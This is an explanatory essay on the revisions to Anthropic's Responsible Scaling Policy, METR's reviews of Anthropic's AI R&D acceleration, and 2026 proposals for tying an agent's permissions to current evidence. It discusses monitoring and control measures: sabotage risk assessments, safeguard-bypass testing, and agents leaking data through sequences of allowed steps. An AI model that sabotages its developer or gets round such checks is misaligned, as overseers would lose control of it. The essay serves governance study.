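The design got its force from the promise to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes version 1.0, in which Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

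The design produced at least one clear success. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic would not have built such strong safeguards without something very like the policy. Building them required many teams with different priorities, and a public goal made those teams cooperate. But he is unsure whether this particular goal was worth all the effort.

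### Eight revisions in under three years

The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as the latest version on 2 December. The last column is a judgement about the overall effect, and Anthropic might dispute some of the entries.

| Version | Effective | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
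| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; allows more time between full evaluations; makes several requirements less specific | Mixed, mostly looser |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; splits the research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
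| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the policy; ends the commitment to pause; adds a public roadmap and Risk Reports | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Explains the research threshold better; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
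| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; shows unredacted reports to fewer staff; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

Some of these changes came soon after the old rule had caused problems. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses under version 1.0, though it thought the risk they posed was minimal. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Version 2.0 then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because, Anthropic said, the shorter one had led to rushed tests. That explanation is reasonable, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic had learned something about testing or simply found the deadline inconvenient.

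Version 2.2 is harder to defend. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered in the same month that it first had to meet that standard. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. Karnofsky adds that some staff had thought the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access, and he considers protecting against them an unrealistic goal for the time available. The narrower rule may well have been right, but because the change came so late, nobody can say whether Anthropic met its original standard.

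Under version 3.0, one threshold covered a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons with far worse consequences than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic described this change in a one-line changelog entry as tracking the danger better, without mentioning that one part of the threshold became stricter and the other laxer.

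### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two compare as follows for three of the thresholds.

| Threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
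| A model that people rely on heavily could carry out serious sabotage | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors it | Make a strong argument that it will not commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Work on ambitious security projects, keep central records of critical work, test models and safeguards, and publish Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that even top-tier states and the company's own leaders could not use the models to cause catastrophe |

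For the two more advanced dangers, Anthropic's column mostly lists work it will do, while the industry column lists results. Anthropic could complete all of that work and still have a model whose weights a foreign state could steal. Under the old design, Anthropic was supposed to stop development if its protection was insufficient, however hard it had tried.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade itself in public and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. One early goal was to develop an in-house method of finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this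 goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was not trivial, since Anthropic had rated its confidence in success as only moderate, but the company chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result itself.

**Risk Reports** appear every three to six months. Each describes what Anthropic's models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. They also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which matters because a model can do harm inside a company long before its public release.

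Outside review of these reports became compulsory only when they cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold, and are "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not properly judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic was already trying to arrange reviews earlier than required, but didn't want to promise them before it knew which organisations could do them.

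Karnofsky openly acknowledges that ending the pause commitment was the biggest change, but Anthropic's official announcement of version 3.0 never uses the word "pause". The changelog entry calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and directs readers to that announcement. A company that loosens a policy should put the most important thing it has given up at the top of the notice, because most of the people affected will read nothing else.

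### Why Anthropic abandoned the old design

One reason was that the thresholds proved much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

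The threshold for AI research has been just as difficult. In version 2.1, Anthropic split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level and kept a threshold close to the higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

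Readers then asked what had to double. Version 3.1 clarified that it was the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In version 3.4's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, which together make a ninefold increase. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so "double the rate" means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

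Anthropic's other main reason was that one company could not achieve some of the safeguards alone. RAND, a US research institute, ranks the security of model weights on a scale whose top level, SL5, should stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. RAND considers SL5 impossible at present and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The old policy never fully defined its higher levels, but Karnofsky writes that people generally took them to require protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

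Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. This argument is serious, but also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models. It depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would overtake it, which outsiders can't easily check.

Ambiguity alone is a weak reason to give up a pause commitment, since a company can decide in advance to apply the safeguards whenever it is in doubt. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 without proof that the danger was real. But that approach works only if the company can afford the safeguards. The old design was hard to keep because it combined an unclear threshold with an extremely costly consequence.

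Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" during assessments to find that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had could have badly damaged the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but it is hard for anyone under that pressure to be sure.

The same pressure can arise with much smaller decisions. Suppose a policy requires a company to switch off its invoice agent if the agent misses more than 1% of forged invoices, and a test finds that it misses 1.2%. The agent's owner has a strong reason to argue that the difference is noise. If exceeding 1% only lowers the agent's payment limit, and the company switches the agent off only at 3%, the owner has much less reason to dispute the 1.2% result.

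### Is a policy that its author can rewrite a constraint?

The main criticism of version 3.0 is that Anthropic removed a commitment as it was about to matter. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concludes that the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that the public must decide whether to trust the company's leaders. He objects that people relied on the promise, some of them in major career decisions, and that Anthropic benefited from their trust, though he doesn't think Anthropic should have kept a foolish promise just because it had made one.

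He supports this with public exchanges. When a critic wrote that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

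Karnofsky first replies that the policy was never so easy to change. He started pushing for the revision in February 2025, and it took a year of work. He also argues that binding promises about a fast-moving technology can commit a company to the wrong thing. People may then follow the letter of a rule they think is pointless, or spend time on it that would have reduced more risk elsewhere. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that a company's embarrassment at missing one is usually incentive enough. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

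Staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, publish their own views on its blog. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say that their initially negative reaction softened. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. They value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. But they fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models.

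The defenders are right that the earlier promise had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to version 1.0, which allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

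The critics are right that version 3.0 went much further than using that exception. Strong safeguards used to be the default, and another developer's behaviour could be a reason to relax them. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them too. It can therefore be the first to cross a threshold without the protections it recommends to everyone else.

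Mowshowitz's claim that no commitments remain is too strong. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish Risk Reports on a schedule and have some of them reviewed. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models are just as dangerous, it must explain that comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These promises are much easier to keep than a promise to pause, but outsiders can check Anthropic's compliance with most of them.

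Karnofsky's point about friction is weaker than it looks. The rewrite was slow because he had to persuade many colleagues. That depended on who worked at Anthropic in 2025, and the policy does not require it. After version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic revised the policy four more times in under five months. Most of these changes were small or improved oversight, but the procedure does not distinguish small changes from large ones.

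Anthropic has also stopped work when it hadn't committed to doing so, as when it halted evaluations in July. But those stops lasted weeks and didn't require it to give up its competitive position. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time and makes a real sacrifice to do so.

### Who may change the policy, and who checks

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog.

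The trust therefore has more power over Risk Reports than over the policy itself. Since version 3.2, it can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Anthropic also needs its approval for any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. But Anthropic only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy. In principle, the board could respond to an unfavorable review by changing the rule that required it, although doing so in public would be embarrassing.

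The public record helps readers see such a move. Anthropic keeps old versions online and has published a marked-up comparison for every revision after version 3.0. It has not published one for version 3.0 itself, which would have marked almost everything as new. Readers had to compare that version with the previous one themselves or rely on others, such as Williams and Freund, to do it.

Employees provide another check, since they can report possible breaches anonymously and the board hears about these reports every quarter. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the full Risk Reports. Version 3.4 guarantees full access for at least 200 people and gives the rest a version with a few redactions. Anthropic has good reason to protect sensitive research as it grows, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important. About once a year,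 a third party also reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

The most obvious gap is that a looser rule can take effect on the day it is published. A company could fix this in its own policy on agents by applying stricter rules immediately but waiting, say, 60 days before applying looser ones. With that wait, Anthropic would have had to announce the change by March to exclude insiders from its security standard in the month the standard first applied. A company could also forbid changes to a threshold while a test against it is under way.

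### Clauses about competitors

Under its current policy, Anthropic responds to competitors in three situations. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case, it will match their safeguards and delay until it has done so. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

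The first two clauses sound demanding but may never apply, because developers know little about one another's unreleased models and Anthropic itself judges whether its evidence is clear or strong enough. Karnofsky himself sees these clauses mainly as a signal of intentions and expects them to do little good or harm as written.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic, and both later added clauses of this kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An internal safety group reviews changes to the framework and advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. The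 board can overrule them. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. The company's decision to adopt the measures in it may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's 2025 clause is the best model for a company that uses agents, because it names an event and lists what has to happen before anyone relaxes a rule. A common argument for giving an agent more freedom is that competitors already do. That may be a good commercial reason, as it seems to have been at Samsung, but it isn't evidence that the agent has become safer.

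### METR's reviews and the November threshold

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times. It has some connection to the policy, because Karnofsky worked with it in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, but it has been willing to criticise Anthropic's assessments. In March METR (2026) assessed an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic, and thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly. In May METR (2026) judged that the research section of the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because of its size and wording and because people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

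The second Risk Report came out in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below double and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

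METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public sentence in August may have been literally correct, but it left out the most important uncertainty. A reader would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below the threshold, when Anthropic's own estimate was almost at it.

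On the same day, METR released a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Its main estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Brinsa attributes this view to most of the METR staff involved and notes that it concerned well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than open-ended ones.

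A range of 1.3 to 3 can't show whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of two. The answer also depends on the baseline. Version 3.0 used progress from 2018 to 2024, while version 3.4 uses the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has observed without much help from AI. Anthropic had refined its thresholds for three years, but careful people with access to its internal data still could not apply this one with confidence.

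METR's study also shows the limits of outside review. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up, which is believable and would itself be a safety concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. The public therefore learned that the August report had understated the acceleration, but has to take much of the reasoning on trust. It learned this 113 days after the date the report covered, which is a long time if progress has doubled in speed.

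Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November, in which the company based this "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had said only that it might meet the threshold imminently. The day before, in a document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That is compatible with the announcement, because since version 3.4 the threshold has covered progress that Anthropic either observes "or expects".

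This outcome partly supports both sides. The critics can point out that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than nine months before it reached a threshold similar to the old policy's highest research threshold. By Karnofsky's own account, crossing the old threshold would have required a pause or slowdown. Anthropic's plan under version 3.4 called mainly for security research, record-keeping, testing and reports, much of which was already under way.

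Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once an admission no longer meant stopping work. Anthropic made such an admission in November, before any model had clearly crossed the threshold. It had narrowed the threshold in July, so that steady overall progress would not count however much of it came from AI, but still concluded that it had met the narrower version. But METR had just published its findings, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing can face legal action, so we can't tell how much the new policy contributed to the admission.

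It is also unclear whether the announcement makes outside review compulsory. Version 3.4 requires it for a heavily redacted report on a model that Anthropic concludes "crosses the threshold". Anthropic has concluded that it has met the threshold, but not that any existing model has crossed it. On a strict reading, Anthropic could wait for the first such model before getting an outside review, though the trust can ask for one sooner. Policy writers can easily miss this question, because a threshold based on forecasts is useful for giving early warning. A company that adopts one should specify which safeguards begin with the forecast and which can wait until an agent shows the ability.

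## Proposals for tying an agent's permissions to current evidence

Companies usually approve an AI agent once and leave the approval in place until somebody withdraws it. Several papers from 2026 propose that a permission last only while the evidence behind it still applies. Anthropic's scaling policy linked safeguards to a model's abilities in a similar way, but people applied it a few times a year. Under the 2026 proposals, software would continually check whether the evidence still applies, while people kept control of the limits. None of the papers tests a complete version in a working company, so they are more useful as a source of designs than as proof that the designs work.

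### How a permission loses its justification

A company can give an employee wide access partly because the employee has professional judgement and a job to lose. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that software has no such restraints, so the company has to rely more on evidence about how the agent behaves. A test result is valid evidence if it is genuine and hasn't expired, but it is applicable only if the agent and its surroundings still match the conditions of the test.

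Suppose the invoice agent passed a test on forged invoices in March. If the company replaces the model in June, the March result is still accurate, but it describes the old system. A new tool can also make the result outdated, because an agent that can now edit supplier records could do harm that nobody tested for. Memory can do the same. An agent that keeps notes on suppliers might record that one of them often changes banks, and then stop treating a new account number as suspicious.

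A permission can also become unjustified even when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent that its owner tested in calm markets. Once prices start to swing sharply, the tests no longer show that it can trade safely. The invoice agent would be in the same position if the company bought a foreign business and invoices began arriving in a language the tests hadn't covered. The agent might handle them well, but the company would have no evidence that it did.

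In Shajari's design, the owner sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Software then uses a policy that people have approved to work out how much of what the ceiling allows is supported by current evidence. The agent can't change the ceiling, the policy or the records. When the agent changes, the company can restrict it to giving advice until it passes new tests, or let it keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies. The company can let it keep all its permissions if the old tests explicitly covered that kind of change.

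Shajari tested part of this on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. The agent began with permission to place live orders of up to $10,000, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the market moved outside the tested conditions, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and let the agent only propose orders. It restored the earlier permissions when the market returned to normal. As intended, a change to the dashboard's colour theme had no effect. A more risk-tolerant policy, given the same evidence, still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. An agent's permissions therefore depend on how much risk somebody decides to take, as well as on the evidence.

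Shajari's software also handles approvals that go out of date before they are used. For example, an agent might get approval for a payment at nine, but the payment might sit in a queue until noon, after the company has cut the limit. The software stamps each approval with a version number that goes up whenever the agent's permissions change, and it rejects approvals with an old number. In the test, it stopped an outdated order before the order reached the simulated broker. It could not have recalled an order that a real broker had already accepted.

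These results show that the program follows its own rules. Shajari wrote both the program and the tests, and has patent applications pending on related ideas. In the tests, the program also received notice when the market had changed, so we don't know how quickly it would detect a real change. The paper proposes widening an agent's permissions in stages or reassessing them after the agent has learned something new, but does not test either idea.

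### Rules about a sequence of actions

An agent can break a rule through a series of steps that are each allowed. It may have good reasons to read the customer database and to email a supplier, but sending the email after reading the database could leak customer data. Ordinary access controls rarely catch this, because they check each permission separately. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes rules that take account of everything the agent has done so far in a task.

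Each rule is a function that gives a number from 0 to 1:

*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ)

Here *A* is the agent, *P* is the list of steps it has taken, *s* is the proposed next step, and Σ is a record shared across all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the next step would break the rule. For example, one rule scores outgoing messages by taking the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed and dividing it by the maximum rating. An email to an outsider scores 0.3 if the most sensitive file the agent has read is rated 3 out of 10, and 0.8 if that file is rated 8.

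The software combines the scores into the probability that the step breaks at least one rule:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁) × (1 − *π*₂) × … × (1 − *π*ₖ)

If two rules score 0.3 and 0.1, the combined score *v* is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. The company chooses thresholds that determine whether the software lets the step go ahead, pauses it for a person or stops the task. The formula is exact only if the rules are independent, and rules about confidential data often overlap. Small scores also accumulate, so ten rules that each score 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, which could block a step that no single rule would have blocked.

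The company's overall aim is to get as much useful work as it can from its agents while keeping expected violations within a budget:

maximise E[sum of *u*] subject to E[sum of *v*_T] ≤ *B*

E is the expected value, *u* is the value of a task, *v*_T is the violation score at the task's last step, and *B* is the company's risk budget. Without *u*, the software could meet the budget by blocking everything. The basic version counts violations, but Kaptein and colleagues note that a company could easily give each kind its own weight.

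Counting only the last step can miss an earlier harmful one. If an agent emails confidential data and then saves a harmless note, the email rule scores the last step zero. A company would do better to count the highest score in each task.

A permission under this system also lapses when somebody edits the agent's instructions or tools. The software takes a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition when the company registers it, and another at the start of each task. If the two differ, the company has to register the agent again. This check is simple and strict, but the fingerprint stays the same when market conditions change or foreign invoices start to arrive, so it can't replace a check on whether the evidence still applies.

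The paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product serves as its example. The product's scores indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities, so a company can't yet treat *B* as a reliable forecast. It would first need many records of agents' work, with human judgments of whether each agent broke a rule.

### More autonomy needs approval, less does not

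In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) address the problem that agents often do the same job differently each time. They asked four AI models 42 database questions, three times each. Depending on the model, all three answers were identical for only 11 to 26 of the questions. Their system analyzes an agent's past work and writes a fixed script for the common version of a task, leaving unusual requests to the agent. The scripted system gave the same output every time on all 456 requests they repeated.

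The agent never sets its own level of autonomy. A script acts without fresh reasoning, so a person must see what would change and approve each script before it takes over from the agent. An alarm or growing disagreement between the script and the agent is enough to return the work to the agent without approval, and a person can withdraw the script at any time.

This asymmetry makes sense because wrongly loosening a rule usually does more harm than needlessly tightening one. Needless tightening makes some payments late, while wrongful loosening may lose the company money it can't recover. The immediate bans on OpenClaw rested on similar reasoning. But tightening is safe only if something else can do the work. Weber and Taneja would have the system confirm that the older method still runs before a script replaces it. The invoice agent's fallback is the company's clerks, so the company should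 check that they still have the time and access to take over before it raises the agent's limits.

To keep approval from becoming a formality, Weber and Taneja propose tracking reviewers' speed and rejections, as IMDA suggests, and also whether they open the evidence. If reviewers approve in seconds, never look at the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the system would stop screening new scripts automatically for that kind of work. They tested the scripts, but not this monitoring or the approval process as a whole.

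The proposals differ on who may restore a permission after a cut. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) lets an agent's authority fall freely and rise again on evidence, up to a ceiling that only the user can raise. Shajari's trading software also restored the $10,000 limit under a policy set in advance. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) propose stricter terms for banks. Every increase would need documented human approval, a time limit and later recertification, while a cut could be immediate.

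A company could reasonably let software restore the invoice agent's permissions after a temporary problem with a known cause, such as an outage in the supplier database. If a new model or an unexplained error led to the suspension, a person should decide whether to restore them, because the old evidence doesn't cover what the agent will do next.

### Changing the rules and changing them back

A governance board also has to change the rules that determine permissions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at Santander's AI lab, would accept a change only with supporting evidence, the owner's approval, regression checks and a rollback plan for returning to the previous rule. Regression checks rerun old cases to make sure the change hasn't brought back a problem the company had already solved.

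Suppose a company wants to raise the ceiling on the invoice agent's payments from $5,000 to $10,000. The evidence would be test results for invoices between those amounts. The regression check would run every forged invoice the company has caught through the system with the new ceiling. The rollback plan would name the person who can restore the old ceiling and the event that would make them do so, such as a single payment above $5,000 on a forged invoice. It would also cover payments already in the queue. Restoring the ceiling doesn't recover money the agent has already sent, so the company could hold each payment above $5,000 for a day during the first month.

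Under the proposal, the policy's owner prepares the change, the risk committee is accountable for it, and internal audit checks the process without running it. This keeps the people who want a higher ceiling on an agent's permissions from making the decision alone.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend trying a new rule in "flag-only" mode first, so that the software records what the rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. This works well for a rule that might obstruct legitimate work, but not for an urgent threat, because attacks would get through while the company collected data. When loosening a rule, the company can keep enforcing the old one and record which extra payments the new one would have allowed. They also recommend logging which version of the policy applied to each action, so that after a rollback the company can find every payment that the faulty version let through.

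De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues have not tested their process for changing policies. They propose a field trial that would measure how often companies roll changes back and whether the rules become too closely fitted to the latest incident. For example, a company that had just paid one forged invoice from a new supplier might ban all new suppliers.

### A payment agent with a $20,000 loss limit

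Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month, an error costs $400 on average, and the board accepts an expected loss of $20,000 a month. If *p* is the share of payments with an error, the limit is:

10,000 × *p* × $400 ≤ $20,000, so *p* ≤ 0.5%

This allows 50 errors a month. By the 3/*n* calculation from Utah's pilots, the agent needs about 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 payments without an error to support a 0.5% error rate. The company makes that many in about two days. If it made twice as many payments, the tolerable error rate would halve and the agent would need twice as many error-free payments, so the test would still take about two days.

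Requiring 600 payments without an error would often fail a good agent, though. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would cost only $4,000 a month, but it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 600 payments. The company could instead check about 1,830 payments and allow up to four errors. Passing would give the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, and the good agent would pass 96% of the time. The company has to choose the test in advance, or a team whose agent failed could keep extending the trial until it passed.

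Now suppose the agent passes, and the company later replaces its model. The table applies Shajari's distinction between valid and applicable evidence.

| What the company had before | After the new model arrives |
|---|---|
| 600 payments without an error | Still a true record, but of the old model; repeat the trial |
| Results of tests with hidden instructions | Repeat, because the new model may fall for different attacks |
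| The test invoices and their correct answers | Reuse on the new model |
| Proof that the bank refuses payments above the ceiling | Still applies if the bank connection is unchanged |
| The estimate that an error costs $400 | Check, because the new model may make different mistakes |
| The rate at which clerks notice errors | Check, because new mistakes may be harder to spot |
| The $20,000 limit | Unchanged, because it is the board's decision and not evidence about the agent |

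It is easy to forget the estimated cost of an error. If the new model makes fewer mistakes but each one costs $1,000, the tolerable error rate falls to 0.2% and the company needs about 1,500 error-free payments.

During the new trial, the agent could still read invoices and match them to orders, but a clerk would approve each payment. If the old model is still available, it could keep making payments while the new one makes proposals, and clerks would check the cases where the two disagree. This takes less work than approving every payment but misses mistakes that both models make, so clerks should also check a random sample of the cases where the models agree. Weber and Taneja also treat a move to a new model as a demotion, because their main check compares each script with the old model's behaviour.

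### Averages can hide rare large losses

Very different risks can produce the same expected loss of $20,000 a month. Suppose ordinary errors cost $10,000 a month, and one payment in 200,000 goes to a fraudster and costs $200,000. The fraud adds another $10,000 to the monthly average, so the agent is exactly at the board's limit. But the company loses about $10,000 in most months and $210,000 roughly once every 20 months, a loss that a small company might not survive.

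Testing helps little with this, because a trial of 600 payments has only a 0.3% chance of including such a fraud. The company would need 600,000 payments without a fraud of this kind to support an estimate of one in 200,000, and that would take five years.

The board therefore needs to set a separate limit, enforced outside the agent, on how much it is willing to lose. If the bank refuses the agent's payments above $5,000, a single fraudulent payment costs at most that much, and fraud at the same frequency adds only $250 to the average monthly loss. The bank should also cap the daily total, since a fraudster could otherwise take the same $200,000 in 40 payments.

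De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would keep payment access and irreversible actions as separate hard limits, so that a low risk score for something else can't cancel them out. Kaptein and colleagues' budget could count a large fraud more heavily, but it would still average that fraud with everything else.

### The cost of constant re-authorisation

If a clerk takes five minutes to check a payment, a trial of 600 payments takes 50 hours. A company could do that for a new model a few times a year, but not every time somebody corrects a typo in the agent's instructions. To reduce this work, Shajari proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that only relevant changes lead to a new decision. The change of dashboard theme was a simple test of this.

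In a separate benchmark, the software took about four millionths of a second to recalculate an agent's permissions. But the benchmark did not include the work of gathering new evidence, which would account for most of a company's costs.

This approach also works only if somebody lists the right dependencies. In the tests, the program worked from a prepared list, and Shajari doesn't claim that keeping such a list takes less work than writing ordinary rules. If nobody at a company notes that its test results depend on the language of the invoices, buying a foreign business won't trigger anything. Making every permission expire after a set period, perhaps six months, limits how long such an omission can last.

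If permissions lapse too easily, an attacker could also send a stream of odd invoices to keep triggering cuts to the agent's permissions and stop the company from paying its suppliers. Shajari suggests asking for confirmation when a signal is ambiguous but acting at once on strong evidence, such as signs that someone has tampered with the software. The company could also restrict the agent only for the suppliers involved, so other payments continue.

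### When automated checks give false assurance

Weber and Taneja provide the best evidence that an automated check can approve bad work. They gave their system 40 reworded questions it should have been able to handle. It accepted 39 and got one of those wrong (2.6%). They then wrote 80 questions to test the limits of the scripts. The system accepted 50 and got 13 of those wrong (26%).

Their main check would have missed 11 of those 13 errors at any level of strictness, because it compares a script's steps with the steps the agent used to take, but not the values the script uses. In one of the reworded questions, the system chose the right script but searched for the category "product-category" instead of "product", so it reported zero resolved support tickets when the answer was 19. An invoice agent could follow every step of the correct procedure and still pay the wrong amount. The company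 therefore also has to check results, for example by comparing payments with suppliers' statements.

An approved script can also become unsafe when the company approves more scripts later, so testing each script once, on its own, can miss the problem. The researchers increased the number of scripts from 5 to 30 and tested the system on questions that none of them could answer. The system wrongly accepted such questions only when there were at least 20 scripts and one of them closely resembled the question, and it then accepted 18.8% of them.

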